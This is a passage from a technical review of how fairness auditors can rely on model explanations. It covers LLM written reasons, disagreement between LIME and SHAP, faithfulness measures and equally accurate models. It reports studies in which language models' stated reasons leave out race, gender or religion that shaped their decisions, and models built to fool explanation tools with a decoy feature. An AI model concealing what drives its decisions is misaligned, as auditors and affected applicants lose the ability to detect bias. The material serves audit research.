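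They then tested this on 30 ambiguous questions about pairs of people. For each piece of information in a question, they compared its effect on the answer with how often the explanations cited it. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o consistently left out social identity, however large its effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear pattern. Sometimes the social identity left out of the explanation had made the model more cautious, not more prejudiced. In one question about a rich man and a poor man, GPT-4o declined to say who was incompetent and cited the ambiguity of the question, but it often chose one of them when the researchers removed the information about wealth.

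In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on a more realistic task, hiring, using real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. Instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in a simple version of the task. But when the researchers added details about the company or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

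Karvonen and Marks used keywords and GPT-4o to search the written reasons for mentions of race or gender, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The prompts had told the models to ignore race and gender, which may have discouraged the models from mentioning them. But employers are likely to give similar instructions, so this does not make the reasons any more useful to an auditor.

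Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unstated influences. A language model proposes characteristics that might affect decisions and writes versions of each application with and without them. The researchers count an influence as unstated if it significantly changes decisions but the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

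Every model had at least one unstated influence. In hiring, the effects of gender and race were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often than for others, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. Training a model to reason did not seem to help, as QwQ-32B had as many unstated influences on loans as a similar model without that training.

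Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related characteristic in 67.5% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a characteristic as mentioned even when the model denied that it mattered, as when Grok called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" in loan decisions. Their figures may therefore understate how often models conceal an influence.

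### Evidence in favour of written reasons

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour. They showed other language models one of its answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

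gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 has a gain of 0.25, because it removes a quarter of the errors. Average gains across 18 models and seven datasets were between 0.11 and 0.37. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

On the Adult dataset, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in sex, race or age than when they did not, but they were about 1.4 times as common when education differed. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations mislead mostly because complicated reasoning is hard for models to describe, rather than because the models are hiding social bias. However, if sex has only a small effect on a model's income predictions, an explanation that leaves it out will rarely mislead.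 Explanations can therefore help predict most decisions and still leave out the small, systematic differences that a fairness audit looks for.

Their own data also included an explanation that concealed a bias. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were reversed, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

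The gains almost disappear on questions designed to provoke social bias. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on the same measure of 0.01 and 0.05 for two Qwen3.5 models and 0.10 for a Gemma 4 model, based on 100 such questions.

By comparing many written reasons, an auditor may detect the influence of gender even when none of them mentions it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared five models' written reasons for hiring decisions on matched résumés. For senior jobs, four of the models used a smaller share of adjectives about competence for women than for men. Differences by race were inconsistent. Of 130 comparisons for senior jobs, 27 showed a significant difference that matched a stereotype and 21 showed one in the opposite direction. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues,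 2025) found that bias in five models' reasoning was only partly linked to bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6.

### Making the decision fit the explanation

Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to match the explanation. Their method removes everything from the question that the model's explanation did not cite, then asks the model again. If the explanation for choosing a nurse does not cite gender, the second version of the question omits gender. On the social bias questions, this reduced the number of hidden influences in the larger Qwen3.5 model from 12 to 6. It did not reduce the number in the smaller model, because that model's explanations cited different information on each run and the method therefore removed different details each time.

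Removing the stated characteristic can also leave proxies for it. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added a college affiliation, several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

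## How to test whether explanation methods agree

A useful test of agreement between explanation methods has to separate differences that hardly matter from those that could reverse an audit's conclusion. An auditor who applies both LIME and SHAP to a loan model will often get two different explanations. The two methods might only swap the fourth and fifth most important features, or one might give being a woman a negative attribution while the other gives it a positive one.

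### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed six measures after asking 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement. Four compare only the k features with the largest attributions, regardless of sign. The other two compare the order of all features, or of a subset the user cares about. None of the six compares the sizes of the attributions, because 24 of the 25 data scientists thought sizes from different methods were not comparable.

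Suppose two methods explain the same woman's score, with each feature's rank in brackets:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | +0.20 (1) | +0.08 (3) |
| Sex | −0.12 (2) | +0.11 (2) |
| Working hours | +0.09 (3) | +0.16 (1) |
| Education | +0.05 (4) | +0.04 (4) |
| Age | +0.02 (5) | +0.01 (5) |

With k = 3, the six measures give the results below. In the formula for rank correlation, d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The last column shows the average result for two random rankings with random signs.

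| Measure | Formula | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists / k | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank / k | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign / k | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank and sign / k | 0/3 = 0 | 0.10 |
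| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order / all pairs | 7/10 = 0.70 | 0.50 |

Four of the six measures ignore signs, so they would give the same results if both methods gave sex a negative attribution. Sign agreement falls to 0.67, but it would also be 0.67 if the methods agreed about sex and disagreed about working hours. An auditor who reads only the summary number can't tell which feature the methods disagree about.

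### The disagreement problem in practice

The 25 data scientists worked at three American companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem and measured it among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients, the rates at which a prediction changes with each feature.

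On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Agreement was generally lower on a German credit dataset and lower still on news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of the picture, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

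Some of these contrasts reflect chance. COMPAS has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random lists of five out of seven share 71% of their features on average, and any two must share at least 60%. Random rankings would have an average pairwise agreement of 0.50 but a rank agreement of 0.14, so feature agreement and pairwise agreement would be expected to be the highest of the measures, as they were. The German credit data have 20 features, which lowers the chance level of rank agreement to 0.05. The negative correlations are better evidence of disagreement, since random rankings have an average correlation of zero.

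In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from the first group, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is dangerous in an audit, because someone who expects a fair model can choose the explanation that leaves out sex.

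Fourteen of the 25 participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method; five had no clear way to decide; and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's 86% figure for participants who used ad hoc rules or were uncertain refers to 12 of these 14, not all 25.

### Why methods disagree

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the methods measure, not in how well they measure it. In the paper's simulated data, one feature averages 2 and raises the outcome by 1 per unit. For a case where the feature equals 2, the gradient is 1, because it measures sensitivity. Gradient × input gives 2, the feature's contribution compared with a value of zero. Integrated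 gradients gives 0 if the reference is the average case. All three values are correct, but they give the feature different ranks.

They then trained networks on data where they knew every feature's true effect, and checked whether each feature's attributions rose and fell with that effect from case to case. When they standardized the numerical features and gave each category its own column, most methods that measure contributions did well and gave similar results, but plain gradients did badly. Even when these correlations are high, feature rankings for one person can differ greatly, because a new baseline can add a constant to all of a feature's attributions without changing the correlation.

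These simulations had no correlated features and no interactions (cases where the effect of one feature depends on another). *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies correlated features and interactions as the two main sources of disagreement. Its example model includes the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is either +1 or −1. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, this term adds 3 to the prediction. A method that considers X₁ alone assigns it 0, because the positive and negative values of X₂ cancel out. A method that removes X₁ from the complete set of features assigns it 3. The Shapley value of X₁ is 1.5, because it splits the interaction equally between the two features.

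Their remedy is to divide the data into regions where the interaction disappears, such as cases with X₂ = +1 and cases with X₂ = −1. On a bicycle rental dataset, three levels of splitting left only 2% to 16% of the original disagreement. But it does not suit every fairness audit. If the interaction involves sex, the best split may be between men and women. Sex would be constant within each region and so have no attribution. The two regions would also have different baselines, so the attribution gaps would no longer add up to the score gap.

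### The noise floor

LIME and KernelSHAP also use random samples, so rerunning the same method on the same case with a new random seed can change the explanation. The size of that change is the noise floor. Sarpong and Commey stress that only this kind of variation shows that a method is unstable. When SHAP and integrated gradients give different rankings, they may be measuring different things.

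An auditor can measure how much disagreement comes from sampling noise by running each method several times and applying the same agreement measure to pairs of runs. Suppose two runs of LIME share 80% of their top three features on average, while LIME and SHAP share 75%. LIME then agrees with SHAP almost as well as it agrees with itself, so the auditor has little reason to look for another cause. If two runs of LIME share 98%, the 75% reflects a real difference between the methods. Exact Shapley values have no sampling noise as long as the reference data stay the same.

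Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they either increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. An auditor who keeps the default settings may see more noise. The amount depends on the model, the number of features and the number of samples, so the auditor has to measure it each time.

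Group averages are much less noisy than individual explanations. Suppose one person's attribution for sex varies between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.03. If errors are independent across people, the gap between the average attributions for 100 men and 100 women varies with a standard deviation of only 0.03 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.004.

### Agreement as a measure of quality

Before Krishna and colleagues' study, researchers took similarity between a new explanation method's rankings and those of established methods as a sign that the new method was faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *Order in the Court*, using two language models and five text datasets. They measured rank correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

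The average correlation between established methods was 0.27. It was 0.43 for the simpler model and 0.11 for the more complex one. Neely and colleagues argue that agreement does not measure the quality of an explanation. If it did, at most one of these methods could explain the complex model. In their view, a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Without a known correct ranking, the correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

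Their objection is sound, but agreement still has some use in an audit. An auditor who reports that marital status is the main source of a gap should know whether that finding depends on the choice of method. Comparing methods can show this, though agreement between them can't establish that the finding is true.

### Disagreement among faithfulness measures

A natural next step would be to score the conflicting explanations for faithfulness and keep the better one. But the scores can conflict as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures. Any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order:

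- **Infidelity** is the average squared difference between the change in the prediction that the attributions imply and the actual change, when someone alters the input. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** is the fall in the prediction when only the features named in the explanation remain. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the fall in the prediction when someone removes the named features. Higher is better.

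Overlapping proxies alone can produce such a conflict. Suppose a model starts with a score of 0.2, adds 0.5 if a person's marital status is "married" or their relationship is "husband", and adds 0.2 for long working hours. A husband who works long hours scores 0.9. One explanation includes only his marital status. Keeping only that feature gives 0.7, so the explanation's sufficiency is 0.2. Removing it leaves the score at 0.9 because "husband" has the same effect, so its comprehensiveness is zero. Another explanation includes only his working hours. Keeping only that feature gives 0.4, so the explanation's sufficiency is 0.5. Removing it gives 0.7, so its comprehensiveness is 0.2.

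The explanation that names marital status therefore scores better on sufficiency, while the one that names hours scores better on comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness would badly mislead an auditor looking for proxies here, because identifying a feature that has a duplicate does not raise an explanation's score.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete, and that whoever uses a measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice American lenders must send stating their main reasons for refusing credit. They examine a bank's proposal to select these reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and find that the notice's purpose supports some of the bank's choices but leaves others open.

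Faithfulness measures for written explanations can also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two such measures gave opposite results on 48% of the explanations for one question-answering dataset, averaged over four language models.

Researchers can also test the faithfulness measures. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. This test requires pairs in which researchers already know which explanation is more faithful. A measure that passes may still be unsuitable for a fairness audit. In Wang and colleagues' hate-speech experiments, the most faithful explanations were not the best at detecting bias.

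### AXE: judging explanations by real cases

Many faithfulness tests change the input and watch the prediction, as LIME and SHAP do. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that such tests favour the explanation methods that resemble them. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases and needs no known correct explanation. It works as follows:

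1. Take the n features with the largest attributions in a person's explanation.
2. Find the k people in the data who are most similar to that person on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the person from its decisions for those neighbours.
4. Repeat this for everyone. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

On this view, a good explanation identifies features that let someone predict what the model will do. Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four conflicting explanations of one diabetes prediction. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each neighbour accounts for 0.2, so SHAP leads integrated gradients by only one neighbour. Averaging the scores over many people makes them more informative.

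The main test used models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model used only race or sex to decide real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, so that a harmless decoy feature appeared most important. For all ten models, explanations that named the protected attribute had higher AXE scores (0.955 to 1.000) than those that named the decoy (0.680 to 0.765). Two older measures that alter the input failed on three and seven of the ten models, respectively.

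Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present the same results as a way to choose between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. They claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. This claim is too strong, because AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses that feature.

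Model 1 from the feature importance discussion shows the difference. It selects everyone who owns a home and does not use the protected attribute A, but 80% of group A = 1 own a home and only 20% of group A = 0 do. An explanation based on home ownership scores 1.00. One based on A would still score about 0.80 with enough neighbours, although A has no effect on any decision. If home ownership matched group membership perfectly, both explanations would score 1.00. The deceptive models were an easy case because the protected attribute alone determined their decisions.

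AXE also ignores signs. The two explanations at the start of this section have the same top three features, so with n = 3 they would get the same score, even though they disagree about the effect of sex. AXE can identify an explanation whose main features have little to do with the decisions, but it can't show which group a feature favours.

### A test for fairness audits

None of these measures shows whether the methods agree about the features behind a gap between groups, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The test below compares attribution gaps instead of individual explanations. It combines ideas from the work above and is not a published procedure.

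This change removes one of the main causes of disagreement. In the earlier example of a model that adds 0.01 to the score for each weekly hour of work, the average attributions were +0.04 for men and −0.04 for women, measured from a reference of 40 hours. Measured from zero hours, they would be 0.44 and 0.36. Working hours would rank far higher in the second set of individual explanations, but the attribution gap is 0.08 in both. The reference cancels out whenever each feature has a separate effect on the score. If features interact, it may not cancel out, so some disagreement can remain.

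The steps are:

1. **Make the methods comparable.** Use the same model, output, people and reference data for every method, and add up the columns that belong to one feature. A different model won't do, even one with the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that such models can have very different attributions, especially when one is linear and the other combines decision trees. If LIME reports slopes, multiply each slope by the person's distance from the average. Otherwise a linear model would give everyone the same attribution and every gap would be zero.
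2. **List the likely proxies in advance.** Choose them by how strongly they are associated with the protected attribute in the data. An auditor who waits for the explanations can always find a feature on which two methods agree.
3. **Compare signs.** For the protected attribute and each proxy, check whether the methods agree on which group the feature favours.
4. **Compare the leading features.** Rank the features by the size of their attribution gaps and count how many of the top three the methods share.
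5. **Compare the results with chance and with the noise floor.** Rerun each method with new seeds to see how often its own signs and top three change.
6. **Resample people.** Draw new samples of men and women from the original ones, with replacement, and recalculate every gap. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each gap. Use the same people for both methods in each repetition. This needs no further explanations, because the auditor already has everyone's attributions.

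Explanation methods can agree by chance more often than it might seem. With ten features, two random top-three lists share 0.9 features on average, an overlap of 30%. They share at least two features in 18% of cases and all three in less than 1%, so two shared features are weak evidence of agreement. The sign of one feature's attribution matches by chance half the time, and five independent signs all match 3% of the time. Proxies are rarely independent, so the true figure would be higher.

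The number of people matters too. If attributions for sex have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.014 with 100 people per group. This is as large as the SHAP gap for sex that Papanikou and colleagues found on Adult.

Suppose an auditor applies the test to a model with ten features and gets these results for the five largest. Positive gaps favour men, and the 95% intervals are in brackets.

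| Feature | Gap, method A | Gap, method B | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | Agree |
| Marital status | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11) | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | Agree |
| Relationship | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) | Conflict |
| Working hours | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | Agree |
| Occupation | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.01) | Undecided |

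The methods share two of their top three features, marital status and working hours, which is not much better than chance. They also agree that sex and marital status favour men, and the auditor can report this if it holds when the methods are rerun. The signs for occupation differ, but both intervals include zero, so this is not a real conflict. This doesn't show that occupation is harmless, because the intervals allow a gap of 0.03 in one direction or 0.05 in the other.

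To investigate the disagreement over relationship, the auditor can treat relationship and marital status as one group, since "husband" and "married" overlap. The combined gap is then in men's favour under both methods, at 0.15 under method A and 0.04 under method B. Resampling again would show whether the 0.04 gap is distinguishable from zero.

The LIME and SHAP results of Papanikou and colleagues agree better when compared by the sign of the attribution gap than by how they order the three datasets. The gap for sex favoured men under both methods in all three datasets. For race on Adult, the comparison of signs is inconclusive because LIME's gap was close to zero.

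### Related methods and legitimate disagreement

Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they share most of their calculations. Suppose each method gets a sign wrong one time in five. If their errors are independent, a sign on which they agree is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 20% of the time, the same as with one method alone.

Neely and colleagues left pairs of closely related methods out of their averages, including integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which averages integrated gradients over several references. On one dataset of film reviews, the correlation between these two methods was 0.97 for the simpler model and 0.50 for the more complex one. For the more complex model, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a less closely related method, was 0.05. An auditor who treated agreement between integrated gradients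 and Grad-SHAP as independent confirmation would overstate the evidence, as happened with the vote among five allocation rules. LIME and KernelSHAP are also related, since both fit a linear model to predictions for artificial cases. If the model being explained behaves oddly on those cases, both explanations could be misleading.

Conversely, two methods can give opposite signs without either being wrong. Reducing Model 2's deduction for group A = 1 from 0.6 to 0.2 makes the score z − 0.2A, where z is home ownership. The marginal attribution gap for A is −0.20, because the model penalizes that group directly. The conditional gap is +0.14, because members of the group are more likely to own a home and so tend to score higher. An auditor who dismissed one value as an error would miss either the direct penalty or the advantage from home ownership.

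Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking the output, the features, the reference data, the treatment of absent features and the approximation error before reporting that two methods disagree. If the methods still disagree about the protected attribute after these checks, the auditor can switch the attribute's recorded value and rerun the model. In the example, changing A from 1 to 0 raises a person's score by 0.2. This test is less reliable for a proxy such as relationship, because changing "husband" to "unmarried" while leaving marital status at "married" describes a person who could not exist.

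## How data encoding, model choice and reference data change explanations

Two auditors can apply the same explanation method to the same census records and get different results. Before the audit, someone decides how to record age and race and which model to train. Each auditor then decides which group to compare people with. Rerunning the method with a new random seed doesn't show how these choices affect the results, because they stay the same in every run.

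### Grouping ages and merging racial categories

Hwang and colleagues tested ordinary encodings on 46,144 ACSIncome records from Virginia. They trained an XGBoost model on exact ages, then grouped the ages into ranges and trained a new model for each grouping. With fewer ranges, age had a smaller average SHAP value and was the most important feature for fewer people. Among people for whom age had originally ranked first, it often fell three to five places. With five or ten ranges, it moved as many as 20 places for some people.

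They conclude that SHAP is highly sensitive to encoding, but this experiment cannot separate SHAP's sensitivity from the model's. When the data records only that someone is between 17 and 41, the model can't use age to distinguish a student from a 40-year-old manager. It may therefore rely less on age and more on other columns, in which case SHAP's lower rank for age is correct.

Merging racial categories had similar effects. When the data distinguished only Asian people from everyone else, the average SHAP value of race fell considerably. But among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature, its average value was higher than before. When the data distinguished only White people from everyone else, the average fell slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Hwang and colleagues also report that merging White people with either Black or Asian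 people can reduce the importance of race to almost zero.

Merging race categories can shrink the attribution for race. Suppose 70% of people are White, 20% Black and 10% Asian, and a model that uses only race gives them scores of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.45. The average score is 0.375, so race has an attribution of −0.125 for a Black person. If someone merges the White and Black categories and retrains the model, it gives both groups their joint average of 0.367, and the attribution for a Black person shrinks to −0.008.

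In this example the merge also makes the model treat Black and White people alike. A real model can recover part of the old difference from other columns, such as occupation. Black people could then still have lower scores, even though race would have an attribution near zero. An auditor can detect this only by keeping the original categories and comparing outcomes across them, even if the model is never given those categories.

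### Comparing the effect of encoding with the noise floor

Patel trained a random forest on Adult with exact ages and kept it fixed. He then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before passing it to the forest. With three ranges of equal width, for example, everyone under 41 became 29. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each grouping, producing 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations in total. He also reran each method on the exact ages with different seeds to measure how much the explanations vary by chance.

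The table shows how much the attribution for age typically changed and how that change compares with the method's noise floor. The SHAP and LIME changes are in different units, so only the ratios are comparable.

| Age ranges | SHAP change | Ratio to SHAP's floor | LIME change | Ratio to LIME's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59.4 | 0.0073 | 3.23 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
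| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 0.0062 | 17.0 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise floor under all six groupings, and LIME's did under only two. LIME's noise floor was about six times as high as SHAP's in raw units, which makes it harder for the ratio of change to noise floor to exceed 1. The lower count therefore does not make LIME the more reliable method. Patel also used the same random draws before and after each grouping, so a ratio of 0.06 means there was an effect, but it was small compared with the difference between two runs.

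SHAP's larger response may also be justified. Patel proved that grouping the ages this way is equivalent to explaining the original forest with the ages of the person and the reference records rounded, so the forest receives a different input. Because Shapley values have a fixed total, any change in the prediction must appear in some feature's attribution, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb it in its constant term. LIME also fits a straight line to a prediction that now rises in steps, which may smooth the steps away.

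Checking the forest's predictions would not have revealed the changes in its explanations. Grouping ages changed the forest's decision for at most 5.8% of people, and its AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. But depending on the grouping, 45% to 94% of people had the same decision as before and a change in SHAP's attribution for age larger than 95% of the changes from rerunning.

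The feature rankings were much steadier. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after grouping was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three features were typically the same. Two runs of LIME on unchanged data had a median correlation of only 0.944.

### Reconciling the two studies

Hwang and colleagues' shift of 20 places is an extreme case for one feature, while Patel's correlation of 0.979 is the median for the whole ranking, so the two results don't contradict each other.

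The two rankings also differ in length. Hwang and colleagues' model had only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts each category of features such as occupation and race as a separate column. Many of these columns may have attributions close to zero, so a slight change in attribution can move age many places. Patel's methods ranked 12 features, with all categories of a feature in one column, although the forest itself received 106 columns.

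In a long list, a large shift by one feature barely affects the rank correlation. If age moves 20 places in a list of 100 columns, 20 other columns each move by one place. The formula for rank correlation then gives

1 − 6 × (20² + 20) / (100 × 9,999) ≈ 0.997

In Patel's list of 12 features, the lowest median correlation, 0.979, is what results if age moves two places and the other features keep their relative order. With three ranges of equal width, SHAP's rank for age changed for 80% of people. An auditor should therefore track the protected attribute's own rank, since the correlation for the whole ranking can stay high even when that rank changes.

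Retraining may account for some of the remaining difference. In a side experiment with 60 people, Patel trained a second forest on grouped ages, and the attributions for age changed about twice as much as they did with the fixed forest and five age ranges. The studies also used different datasets and kinds of model, so we cannot tell from their results how much each difference matters.

Neither study measured attribution gaps between groups. If grouping ages lowers the attribution for age by 0.02 for both men and women, the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes if men and women differ in age, or if the model treats age differently for them.

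### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Developers usually choose a model for its accuracy, but many models may be about equally accurate. These models can rely on different features, as can two training runs on correlated features, so their explanations can differ even when each is right about its own model.

Thackshanaramana measured such differences among five models, four based on decision trees and one logistic regression, using only cases in which all five made the same decision. In 35.4% of the comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their SHAP explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

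For 200 people in the Adult dataset about whom XGBoost and the logistic regression agreed, XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who looked only at the top three features would notice sex in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost.

These numbers probably overstate how far equivalent models differ. The models made the same decision in each case but may have given it very different probabilities, such as 0.55 and 0.95, and SHAP explains the score rather than the decision. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79.2% against about 82% for the tree models. Thackshanaramana used different versions of SHAP for the trees and the logistic regression, which may have added to the disagreement. The difference between the two kinds of comparison was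 0.08 with LIME, compared with 0.26 with SHAP.

The paper's main control is weak too. Retraining XGBoost with new seeds gave identical explanations, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that only the kind of model matters. But XGBoost training involves no randomness with default settings, so every seed would produce the same model. Where training does involve randomness, the kind of model is not the only cause of differences in explanations. Among neural networks, 34.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5.

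Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a case where the decisions were fairly stable but the models were not. Since 2009, Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo built replacements for it from about 17,500 releases and 43 features. Each replacement adds up whole-number weights to produce a score, so the weights are its explanation.

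The researchers collected 78 such systems with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. Two systems chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements involved people close to the threshold. Yet the weights varied widely, so an inmate could get the same prediction from two systems for different reasons.

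Some of that variation may be harmless, because doubling every weight and the threshold leaves the predictions unchanged. The direction of an effect also could not differ between systems, because Singh and Castillo coded every feature so that higher values meant higher risk and allowed no negative weights. They did not measure how often the main reasons for an inmate's prediction would change.

One proposal is to give each inmate the lowest risk that any of the 78 systems assigns. On the test data, this wrongly labelled 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for scoring systems trained without the search for smaller group differences. It also missed more of those who did reoffend, 31.1% compared with 17.0%. An explanation would have to come from whichever system gave the lowest score, so two inmates with the same risk might receive reasons from different systems.

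### Claims about the model and claims about the data

Suppose two lending models are equally accurate, but only one relies on sex. An auditor of that model can't say that the data make this reliance unavoidable, or that sex is the cause of unfair lending in general. The other model also weakens the developer's defence, since the same accuracy was possible without relying on sex.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of how much freedom developers have to choose a convenient explanation. For each feature, it calculates the share of near-optimal models that have the feature in their top k. The measure is 100% minus the highest of these shares. If working hours is in the top three for 40 out of 50 models, and no other feature appears more often, the measure is 20%.

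This measure could wrongly reassure a fairness auditor. If working hours is among the top three features for all 50 models and sex is among the top three for 25, the shortfall is zero, even though a developer could easily choose a model whose explanation leaves out sex. The auditor needs to know the share of models with sex in the top three.

### Reporting only what all good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, suggest reporting only the statements on which all good models agree. Their method has four steps:

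1. Choose how much worse than the best model a model may be and still count as good.
2. For each feature, find its lowest and highest attribution among all the good models. If one is negative and the other positive, leave the feature out.
3. Say that one feature matters more than another only if this is true in every good model.
4. Leave the remaining pairs unranked.

Laberge and colleagues applied this to two men in the COMPAS data: a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a risk score of 6 out of 10, and a 54-year-old white man with three priors and a score of 3. They trained models to imitate the scores and asked which features explained the difference. In the best model, being Black raised the younger man's score. But some models whose training loss was within 2% of the minimum gave race a negative attribution. In every model within that 2%, the younger man's age raised his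 score and mattered most.

They conclude that the difference between the two men's scores can reasonably be explained without race. This is weak evidence about COMPAS itself, which they could not access. The best model put the two men 2.4 points apart, but its typical error on new cases was 2.1 points. With errors that large, many different explanations of the gap will fit the data. Race is left out of the report because the good models disagree about it, and the real COMPAS could count race against Black defendants, as some of those models do.

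Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees on the Adult dataset and considered every random forest containing at least 798 of them. One woman earned more than $50,000, but the forests gave her a probability of only 0.04 to 0.20 of doing so. Sex had an attribution close to zero in every forest. They suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models would have relied on her sex.

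That argument goes too far. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are bound to resemble each other. Sex was often among the top three features in Thackshanaramana's logistic regression, which was trained on the same dataset. Papanikou and colleagues' results for Adult also suggest that a small attribution for sex does not rule out an effect through marital status or relationship.

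Agreement among good models is useful for claims about what the data support. For auditing a model already in use, Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should instead bring out the differences between models. If one model rejected an applicant because of her sex, it doesn't help her to learn that other models would have based their decisions on other factors.

### Choosing whom to compare a person with

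In the COMPAS example, the white man served as the reference, so the attributions explained the difference between two people. The reference is usually a sample of everyone in the training data. Changing the reference changes which comparison the attributions explain, and can change the attributions a lot.

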